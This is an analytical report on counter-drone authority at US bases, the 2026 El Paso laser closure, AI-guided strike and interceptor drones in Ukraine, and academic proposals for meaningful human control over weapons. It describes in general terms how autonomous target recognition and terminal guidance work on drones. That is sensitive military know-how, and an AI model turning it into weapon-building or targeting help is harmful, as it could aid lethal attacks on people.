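| Bases covered | Nine missions | Two more categories, including other closed sites that the Secretary certifies as critical to national defence |
| Who puts a base on the list | The military services, with conflicting lists | Service secretaries, who may pass the task to the chiefs of their services |
| Who may operate the equipment | Troops and civilian staff | Trained contractors as well |
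| Where commanders may act | Narrower defensive zones | Beyond the fence |
| What counts as a threat | Narrower criteria | Unauthorised surveillance as well, judged on the "totality of circumstances" |

According to the fact sheet, the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders as much flexibility as possible. Each commander had 60 days to write procedures for their base. The fact sheet names no rank below the commander, so these procedures presumably specify who may order a jammer turned on in the middle of the night. If the procedures don't specify this, the new authority will be of little use against a drone launched from a van.

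The surveillance rule matters most for the balance between speed and care. Commanders could already act in self-defence against a drone that was clearly attacking, if the base had the means to stop it. The guidance also lets them act against drones that are only watching. Waiting a few minutes to act against one of these lets it gather information but does not lead to deaths. However, a drone carrying a camera and one carrying a bomb can look alike until the last seconds.

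The law still sets limits on commanders. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA before it issues guidance or takes other steps that might affect civil aviation. If the Secretary of Transportation reports a danger to civil flights, the Secretary of Defense must consult on how to reduce it but does not have to stop. Commanders must also consider the risk of injury and, where practicable, identify or warn the operator before disabling the drone. The authority expires at the end of 2030.

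Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) supports the commanders with training, purchasing and technical advice. Hegseth created it in August 2025 to replace an earlier counter-drone office, and Congress then wrote it into law. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to DroneLife (2025). The task force coordinates the counter-drone effort, but a local commander decides whether to act against a particular drone.

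### The memoranda of September and November 2026

Hegseth next turned to the officials who approve equipment. His memorandum of 28 September requires them to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarises its main instructions:

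- Anyone who denies a request to employ counter-drone equipment must give written reasons and send them to JIATF-401.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.
- Legal reviews of the weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information, and the services should share the results.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
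- Officials should grant temporary or conditional approval where tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

The memorandum does not change the rules on when a base may act against a drone, and it does not permit anyone to break the law. If an official ignores a request for 30 days, the request goes to Hegseth's office and does not count as approved.

The ban on repeated safety reviews is sensible if "use" includes the surroundings. A laser that is safe over an empty desert may be dangerous beside an airport, and an official who counted both as the same use would skip a review that was needed. Ten days is enough for lawyers to examine a familiar jammer, but it may be too short for a weapon with a new automatic mode, because the lawyers would first need test results showing how it chooses targets.

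A corrected version, dated 5 November, instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401, according to Vincent. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The September version had named a deputy general counsel responsible for unmanned systems and stated that this lawyer's office would help to coordinate a fielding review. The new version drops that sentence, so it no longer states who coordinates the review, but it keeps the deadlines for everyone else. The change may be only administrative, since a footnote explains that the correction removes references to the deputy. It does not abolish fielding reviews, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires legal review and testing.

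### How recording refusals changes incentives

Suppose an official thinks that a jammer has a probability p of causing a serious accident. The official expects an amount of blame B if the accident happens, and a personal cost D for refusing the request. An official who cares only about blame will refuse when

p × B > D

Under the old system D was close to zero, because nobody counted refusals and the official was not held responsible when a base had no jammer. The official therefore had reason to refuse almost anything. If B is 100 and D rises to 1, the official refuses only equipment with more than a 1 per cent chance of an accident. If D rises to 5, the threshold becomes 5 per cent, although the jammer is as dangerous as before.

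Raising D is reasonable, since leaving a base undefended has real consequences that officials used to be able to ignore. Written reasons also help, because a requester can answer them and a later reviewer can learn from them. The label "risk of inaction" is the weaker part of the scheme, because it describes every refusal as a danger, even one that prevented an accident, and doesn't distinguish a nuclear submarine base from a quiet warehouse. *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Ross himself warned an industry forum in November that people who feel vulnerable can easily mistake that feeling for evidence of a threat. He advised anyone buying counter-drone equipment to ask first what the threat was.

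An official who refuses a request must also defend the refusal to a task force whose job is to get the equipment into use. Its spokesman said in October that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The task force also keeps the technical data, hazard assessments and threat intelligence for safety reviews. Hegseth could correct much of this by having officials record a "risk of action" for each approval and report any interference or mistaken shot that followed, which would give them a reason to fear wrongly approving a request as well as wrongly refusing one.

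### The laser at El Paso

On 11 February 2026 the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, for ten days. It lifted the order within hours, after airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures and some medical flights had taken other routes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Pentagon had stopped an incursion by Mexican drug cartel drones.

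Two people familiar with the events gave a different explanation in an Associated Press report carried by The Texas Tribune (2026). They said the Pentagon had allowed Customs and Border Protection, the civilian border agency, to use an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the city. One said nobody had coordinated this with the FAA, which closed the airspace to protect airliners. The Pentagon and the FAA had been due to discuss the matter later that month. The city's mayor and its member of Congress said they had no advance notice of the closure.

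Later events support the second explanation. C4ISRNET (2026) identifies the weapon as the AMP-HEL and reports that the FAA's safety assessment of the laser was a direct result of this incident and another in Texas. Cartel drones also do not easily explain such an unusual step, because the government detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in the second half of 2024, nearly 150 a day, without closing a city's airport. The public accounts do not name the Pentagon official who gave permission.

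Two weeks later the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the southeast, to destroy a drone that seemed threatening. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin 2026), and the FAA closed more airspace. Because the drone carried no one, the mistake did far less harm than those of the Vincennes or the Patriot crews, but again the people firing did not know where friendly aircraft were. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both events, according to a Reuters report on her office's website (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth 2026).

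A laser endangers aircraft well beyond its target. If the drone is 2 kilometres away and 500 metres up, a beam that misses it will be 2,500 metres up at a distance of 10 kilometres. Airliners climb and descend at that height, and the light could dazzle a pilot. The operator can see the drone on a screen but may not know what aircraft are behind it. The FAA removed that danger by closing the airspace, a precaution Iran's officials had failed to take in 2020. It had to do so abruptly because it had not examined the weapon beforehand.

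The tests took place in March at the White Sands range in New Mexico, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were meant to address the FAA's concerns. On 10 April the FAA announced that the laser, with proper controls, did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. The two agencies then agreed to pre-authorise its use, so crews may fire it under defined conditions without a new emergency closure each time, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The process took 58 days from the closure. Had the Pentagon gone through it first, the border would have lacked the laser for about two months, but the FAA could have set the conditions before anyone fired.

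### The agreement between five departments

On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a common process for approving counter-drone equipment. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of each proposed system, supply data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it thinks these steps are insufficient, it can take its own measures, including restricting airspace (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Officials also plan a shared list of approved technologies.

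This should keep the FAA from again learning about a weapon too late, but the announcement gives it no power to forbid a system. Its strongest tool is still grounding airliners to protect them, as it did at El Paso. The departments have not published the text, and the FAA's acting deputy administrator, Liam McKenna, said that anyone who wants it must file a freedom of information request. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a base must wait for the assessment before it uses a new weapon, or what happens when the Pentagon and the FAA disagree.

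### How much authority should be local

The argument for local authority is strong once a drone is approaching. A commander may have only one or two minutes to decide, but knows the base and can see whether the drone is heading for a fuel store or drifting over a car park. Referring the decision to a distant headquarters would add delay, and the staff there might know no more than the commander. Drones also have nobody aboard, so a mistaken shot at one is easier to tolerate than a mistaken shot at a crewed aircraft.

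Retaining higher approval makes more sense for the choice of weapon. Jamming, bullets and laser beams all travel beyond the fence, where the commander has less information than the FAA and less reason to worry about the consequences. This choice comes weeks or months before a drone arrives, so reviewing it carefully doesn't delay the crew. The long incursions also weaken the case for haste, because when a swarm stays for an hour, the base has time to call air traffic control. The April agreement comes closest to a good division of authority. Under it, agencies settle in advance where and how a laser may operate, and the people on site decide when to fire within those limits. Hegseth is right to attack approvals that took months, but his memoranda put the same pressure on needlessly repeated paperwork and on the one review that might have kept El Paso's airport open.

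Better incident data could show how far to go. Local authority is worth its risks if

a × H > b × C

where a is the number of harmful drones that it stops and a slower process would have missed, H is the average harm each would have done, b is the number of additional mistaken or unsafe engagements, and C is their average cost. The two Texas incidents are examples of b. Estimating a is harder, because a drone may escape when approval is slow, but also when the base has no equipment or the jammer doesn't work, and local authority cures only the first of these.

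Section 130i now requires the Pentagon to publish annual reports that could supply part of the answer. They must state how many times it detected drones and acted against them, and whether it destroyed or disabled any improperly. The first was due by mid-June 2026. The reports need not include the time between detection and decision, the reason a base failed to act, or near misses with civil aircraft. JIATF-401 could add the missing comparison by recording what happened afterwards at each base in its file of refusals. The label given to the refusals would be justified if drones did serious damage at bases that had asked for equipment and not received it, but the reviewers were right to be careful if the main effect was that hobbyists' drones were left alone.

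## Drones in Ukraine: approval before the radio link is lost

On the front line in Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that a pilot may lose contact with a drone before it reaches its target. Attackers therefore have to approve a strike while the link works, and software on the drone then finishes the attack. A base commander in Texas also has to approve early, but because there may be too little time to approve a shot once a drone is incoming.

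### A typical strike

Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. One FPV strike takes three to six people. Each drone has a pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to engage. A strike usually runs as follows:

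1. A reconnaissance drone or another sensor finds a possible target.
2. The commander studies the picture and decides whether to attack.
3. The engineer arms the drone, and the pilot flies it towards the target.
4. The pilot finds the target on the drone's own camera and marks it.
5. Software steers the drone into the marked target, with or without a link.
6. The unit checks the result, often from a second drone.

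This is approval control. The commander can refuse before launch, and the pilot can refuse before marking the target. CSIS doesn't give the commander's rank or say when a higher headquarters must agree.

The software in step 5 provides terminal guidance. It keeps the target's image in view and corrects the drone's course until impact. It is useful even without jamming, because hills, distance and the curve of the earth also break the radio link, especially as the drone descends. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

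A drone can carry out an approved attack after losing its radio link, but the pilot can no longer cancel it. If the pilot marks a target and then sees a civilian car stop beside it, the pilot can call off the attack only if the drone still receives signals.

Terminal guidance has spread because it makes attacks more likely to succeed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent and cut the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are roughly consistent, since a target would take about seven drones on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But they come from people who make or use these drones,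 and units counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough.

### Holding, recognising and choosing a target

News reports often call all such drones "autonomous", although their software may do very different things.

| Function | What a person has chosen | What the software does | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a target | One object on the screen | Follows that object and steers into it | Routine on both sides |
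| Recognising a type of target | An object, or an area and a type | Marks whatever looks like a tank, a launcher or a drone | Routine as an aid to operators |
| Choosing a target unaided | At most a place and some target types | Picks the object to attack without anyone's consent | Tests and limited combat use |

There is strong evidence that drones routinely hold a target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood Russian drone, has this function. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. The standard software follows contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Hunder reported in November 2025 that some guidance systems were already in thousands of Ukrainian drones. By August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted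 more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use and wanted them on every unmanned system at the front, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026).

Recognition software can change what the pilot has approved. Mex said his software recognises cars and motorcycles. If he places the marker when the drone is still 2 or 3 kilometres away, the software moves it onto the vehicle. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes a test in which a pilot marked points near a moving minivan and the software shifted its aim to the van. This helps when there is only one vehicle, but if two are close together, the software may aim at the wrong one, perhaps after the radio link is lost.

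Ukraine's "middle strike" drones, which fly up to 200 kilometres behind the front, rely even more on recognition. According to the Defence Ministry, an operator flies the drone to a designated area, then onboard software takes over, looks for military equipment, marks a target and dives (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). If the target is an air defence position, the software finds the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", according to a ministry statement quoted in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026).

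The ministry also says that the final decision stays with a human. That is true in the ordinary sense if an operator confirms the object the software marked. If the ministry counts sending the drone to the area as the decision, the person has pre-authorised a type of target and the software picks the individual target. The ministry's June account mentions no later confirmation. At the time of CSIS's earlier study, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so its rules did not specify what counted as the final decision.

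### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which proposes a wider American definition of autonomous weapons, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself. It also states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which seems to contradict the first statement. The second statement is based mainly on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres.

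Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) was cautious about them, discussing what the drone would mean "if these reports are true". Later wreckage gave the findings more support. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems. In September, Mezha reported that the electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov knew of at least three without a modem, and V2Us recovered in October and November had no communications equipment.

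However, some V2U drones still have a radio link. One from February 2026 carried a Chinese mesh modem, which lets drones relay video and control signals from one to the next, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that an operator can also fly the V2U like an ordinary FPV drone.

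If a drone has no modem, nobody was steering it at the end, but it may have been flying to programmed coordinates, as a cruise missile does, rather than choosing its own target. The onboard equipment is better evidence of whether it chose the target. The V2U drone contains a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for finding objects in camera images.

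CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But the V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group in May. This makes the attack weaker evidence that the drones chose their targets without an operator. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

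An attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides better evidence. A Molniya with more advanced equipment than the standard model flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. People had programmed it to go to the station, but it selected the exact target there, most likely propane tanks, by itself. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes this account to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. The drones had Jetson Orin computers and no antennas, and because the software was not encrypted, the examiners could read which kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs what the computer was. Ukraine is a party to the war, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published photographs show other drones from the city, not the one that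 killed the three. Even so, readable target software is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna.

Ukraine has run similar experiments. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites a June 2026 report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a drone manufacturer who confirmed the mission, apparently the only one of its kind. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said that another drone that picks targets without a radio link had carried out test strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

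CSIS's two statements are consistent only if they use different standards. In the first, an autonomous drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and method of attack. Nobody has shown that a drone in this war can do that. The second is defensible under the Pentagon's lower standard, which requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably met that standard, in an area people had chosen. "Fully autonomous" still overstates what Russia has in service, because the evidence covers only a few drones, which Russia seems to have been testing.

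### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine also has to stop Russia's long-range attack drones, the propeller-driven Shahed and faster jet-powered versions such as the Geran-4. Their speed, like jamming, limits human control. Mobile fire groups, which shoot at the drones with machine guns from the ground, used to have about a minute to react. Against the faster drones they may have as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). At 600 kilometres per hour, the top speed reported for a Geran-4, a drone covers one kilometre in six seconds.

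An interceptor drone meets the attacker further away, so its operator can decide earlier. Suppose a radar detects an attacker 30 kilometres from the launch site, preparation takes 30 seconds, and the interceptor averages 80 metres per second and must meet the attacker 5 kilometres out. The formula used earlier for warships gives a decision time of nearly seven minutes if the attacker flies at 50 metres per second, and about one minute at 160. That is enough time to approve a launch, but each pilot can fly only one interception at a time, so in a large raid Ukraine may have too few pilots even when there is time to approve every launch.

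Manufacturers differ in how late they leave the human decision:

- **P1-Sun.** The software spots a Shahed and marks it on the screen. The pilot flies closer, orders the interceptor to follow, and gives a second order to strike at the end.
- **LITAVR.** The software highlights a target up to 2 kilometres away, and the operator presses "Intercept" after confirming it by eye. The pilot can still control the engine or blow up the interceptor remotely, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*.
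- **MaXon's interceptor.** The operator selects a target with one click before launch, and the interceptor then flies out, recognises the Shahed and hits it.

Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that MaXon's system automated 95 per cent of the work of an interception in a combat trial. SkyFall, which makes the P1-Sun, told Varenikova that it was testing interceptors that launch by themselves after a radar detects an attack. It also said that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions overall, so most interceptions still relied on human pilots in mid-2026.

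Ukraine's published success rates cover all its defences together. The overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). Jet-powered drones are harder to stop. The Air Force reported on 30 September that it had shot down or jammed a record 84 per cent of them (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). Four weeks later the General Staff put the rate for the Geran-4 at nearly 60 per cent, and at 80 per cent in some attacks (Murdoch, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*, 2026). The lower figure may not mean that the defences got worse, since the earlier one was a record and included other jet drones.

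These figures come from one side in the war. They also count kills by fighter jets, guns and jamming as well as interceptors, so they cannot show how much AI contributed. The defenders also depend on radio links. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interruptions to the Starlink satellite internet service threatened recent progress in intercepting drones.

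Automated turrets are meant for the last few seconds of an attack. Костенко (2026), in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*, cites the Air Force as saying that Ukraine already uses AI in them. Ukraine's defence AI centre plans for people to keep pulling the trigger, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*. With six seconds left, that person can do little more than approve the computer's aim. Such limited control is easier to justify over Ukraine than near a working airport, because the country closed its airspace to airliners in 2022. But Ukraine's own fighters and interceptor drones still share the sky with the attackers, and an automated gun has to tell them apart.

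### What the Delta software changes

Ukrainian units share information through Delta, a program that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map of the front in eastern Ukraine. CSIS reports that Delta now combines data from drones, satellites, microphones and electronic warfare sensors with allied intelligence and messages from civilians. It also streams live video, helps identify friendly forces, and keeps drones out of one another's way.

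With Delta, a commander can see a target without relying on one pilot's description, and other units can warn that the vehicle is theirs. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the operator near Tehran in 2020 had no such shared view. Delta lets more people object to a strike, but seeing the target does not give them authority over the strike. According to CSIS, Delta grew out of the needs of front-line units and was not designed to let senior commanders manage every fight.

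Delta cannot ensure that the picture its users share is correct. If software labels a civilian van as a military vehicle and ten officers see the same label, their agreement is little evidence that the label is right, as in the Vincennes case. The picture also becomes less useful once the attacking drone loses its radio link. A second drone may show people walking up to the target, but nobody can send that information to the attacking drone.

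### How an approval ages

Ukraine's policy that a human must decide on every strike does not specify how long before impact the decision may come. Better target-recognition software can lengthen that interval. CSIS's earlier study found that the range at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A pilot can therefore hand over control earlier, before jamming breaks the link, but a human then also last sees the target earlier.

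The risk can be estimated for a place that people enter at random, on average once every T seconds. The chance that at least one person arrives during the t seconds between approval and impact is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres per second and one arrival every ten minutes.

| Last human decision | Time until impact | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Target marked at 300 metres | 12 seconds | 2% |
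| Target marked at 1 kilometre | 40 seconds | 6% |
| Target marked at 2 kilometres | 80 seconds | 12% |
| Launch without a link, 50 kilometres away | 33 minutes | 96% |

A gas station in a city would be far busier than this, while a trench under constant watch might have no civilians nearby for weeks. Approval at launch can therefore be reasonable for a strike on a tank in an empty field but almost meaningless for a strike in a public place.

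Target movement is less of a problem when the software only tracks the vehicle that the pilot marked, because the drone follows it. When the software searches for a type of vehicle, the approved lorry may have left, and the drone may attack another one that nobody has looked at. Armoured vehicles are distinctive, but Calibre Defence points out that both armies drive civilian vehicles near the front, and camera images may not show whether a soldier or a farmer is inside.

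Artillery crews face a milder form of this problem, because they cannot recall a shell either. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone, unlike a shell, can check what is there before it strikes. This is a good argument for software that checks for reasons not to strike. But according to its examiners, the Zaporizhzhia software had learned to find targets, and a drone trained only for that will attack the propane tank whether or not someone is standing beside it.

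### Testing at the front

Ukraine does much of its testing in combat. MaXon's interceptor went from prototype to its first successful combat use in less than a year. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* notes that the trial took place over the Kharkiv region, against real targets and under active jamming. SkyFall has trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. It also flies replica drones, but could never fly enough of them to train the system.

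Combat quickly shows developers how the enemy is adapting. Russia has put jammers on its Shaheds and painted vehicles in zebra stripes to confuse recognition software. Tests on a peacetime range might not have included either measure. Developers can retrain their models on the new combat videos.

Combat is less useful for measuring reliability. By the formula for test results given earlier, one successful interception is consistent with almost any failure rate. Software can learn what a Shahed looks like from thousands of interception videos, but these show little of the friendly aircraft it must learn to leave alone. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, which is enough time to learn the controls but probably not to learn when the software is likely to be wrong.

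Attacks on people are the hardest to assess. In one of SkyFall's forest tests, staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and a drone's software locked on to one and waited for the pilot's order. The test showed that the software could find a person, but not whether it would distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. Varenikova reports that telling friend from enemy remains a major challenge.

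A side that uses drones without a link may have no record of what they hit. The manufacturer quoted by Tom's Hardware said the drones in the 2024 test had no link to their operators and sent back no video. If 50 of 1,000 such attacks hit the wrong target and the unit later learns of only five, it will calculate an error rate of 0.5 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. Developers will have no footage of the other 45 to help them correct the software.

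Ukrainian investigators could study the software of the drones used in Zaporizhzhia partly because some failed to explode. The Russian developers had lost the drones and any video stored on them, so the Ukrainians held the record of what happened.

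## Proposals for matching human control to the time available

A Ukrainian pilot who marks a target and then loses the radio link has approved the strike but can no longer call it off. To discuss whether that is enough control, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners usually use the term "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 has promoted since 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's signal, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

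Roff and Moyes ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention, and people who are accountable for the result. Human action is timely if a person starts the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Another system or process may then intervene, within anything from picoseconds to days. The automatic block that should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at friendly jets would count as timely intervention. The concept is flexible enough for missile defence, but it does not specify what a person must still be able to do in the last seconds. Four more specific proposals disagree about this.

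### An example: a ship's gun on automatic for six hours

Suppose the captain of a warship near a civil air route expects a missile attack and wants to leave the ship's last-defence gun on automatic for six hours. An operator watches the gun and can press "hold fire". The gun's radar detects objects 5 kilometres away, the computer needs 4 seconds to track and classify them, and the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres. Ten civil aircraft an hour fly low enough to come within its range. All these figures are invented.

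| Approaching object | Speed | Time for the operator before the gun fires |
|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 900 m/s | None |
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 6 seconds |
| Climbing airliner | 130 m/s | 19 seconds |
| Helicopter | 60 m/s | 46 seconds |

The civil aircraft that the gun must not hit are also the slowest objects it encounters, so six seconds is the wrong figure for judging how much control the crew could have if an airliner were mistaken for a threat.

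### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) ranks human control in five levels. He wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts.

| Level | Division of work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
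| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 (approval control) and level 4 (veto control) because of how people reason under pressure. Deliberate reasoning needs attention and memory, so stress or haste easily disrupts it. People then fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, in which they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever a computer suggests, and ignore missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may seem hostile until someone looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. An operator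 with only a brief chance to veto an attack has no time to look around. Sharkey also argues that veto control undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

Sharkey would forbid the gun on automatic, which is level 4. Switching to approval control would not help, because he also considers level 3 unacceptable. The guidelines make no exception for incoming missiles, and since no crew can deliberate about a target in six seconds, taken literally they rule out the gun in the situation for which navies built it. The objection to automatic fire is much stronger for airliners and helicopters. Nineteen seconds is too short for careful thought, but the captain can deliberate hours earlier and order that the gun never fire automatically at anything that slow.

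Sharkey's evidence also fits approval control better than veto control. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. His example of a hurried veto is from 2003 (he dates it to 2004), when the Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Only the F/A-18 case fits veto control, because the crew that hit the Tornado had decided to fire.

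### Strong control by default, with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, adopt Sharkey's levels with small changes but reject the idea that one rule can suit every weapon. Their 2019 paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, gives human control three purposes: to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, to ensure that someone can be held responsible for a crime, and to keep decisions about life and death with a moral agent.

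Under this scheme, levels 1 and 2 apply to every weapon by default. Governments may allow weaker control only by international agreement, through "if-then" rules that specify what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of stricter control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposed exceptions include defence against incoming missiles. In 2019 they accepted veto control only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. They named the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, when these protect inhabited sites or vehicles from shells, rockets and missiles. Their later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), narrows this to "exclusively anti-materiel" defence, meaning defence against equipment. One of its sample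 rules also requires a "sufficiently structured" setting. Its examples of fully structured settings are deserts and the high seas, where no civilians are present.

The gun in the example does not easily meet either condition. Phalanx is also meant for use against aircraft, which may have people inside, and Amoroso and Tamburrini require at least approval control for inhabited targets, even in a structured setting. The captain could meet the first condition by limiting the gun to missiles, but a busy air route is hardly a structured setting. The gun would probably have to operate at levels 1 and 2, where it is useless against a missile. Far out at sea, the same gun could stay on automatic. The proposal therefore gives a navy good reason to move the ship or have the airspace closed, but it does not help a captain who can do neither.

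In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a special regime for attacks that require a response faster than human reactions, with a display that might use colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. They concede that people may be unable to follow some defensive functions. This is realistic, but it blurs their line between levels 4 and 5. Nobody can veto the first burst at the 900-metre-per-second missile, so against that target the gun is in practice fully autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject full autonomy unless strict limits on time and space make each targeting decision traceable to a person. Ten minutes of operation in closed airspace might meet that test, but six hours beside an air route almost certainly would not.

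The scheme's most demanding requirement is international agreement. A government that needed automatic defence against a new kind of missile might wait years for others to consent. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a strict default prevents governments from granting themselves exceptions. They think American policy already does much of what they want, since the Pentagon's directive exempts only a limited class of defensive weapons. But they object that senior officials can override the directive.

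### A directive signed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt asks whether a commander can make the decision before the emergency and still be responsible for it. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive that records which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for a period when a weapon will act too fast for people to follow or will be out of contact with them.

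The commander in charge of preparing the directive signs it and must know the weapon thoroughly. Lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators help to write it. They rehearse fast engagements in slow motion so that the commander can think through each choice. Higher commanders need only a summary of the main decision points and limits, but Devitt suggests that they must understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility.

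Devitt leaves the exact contents to each country but proposes nine headings. The entries for the gun below are invented.

| Heading | Possible entry for the gun |
|---|---|
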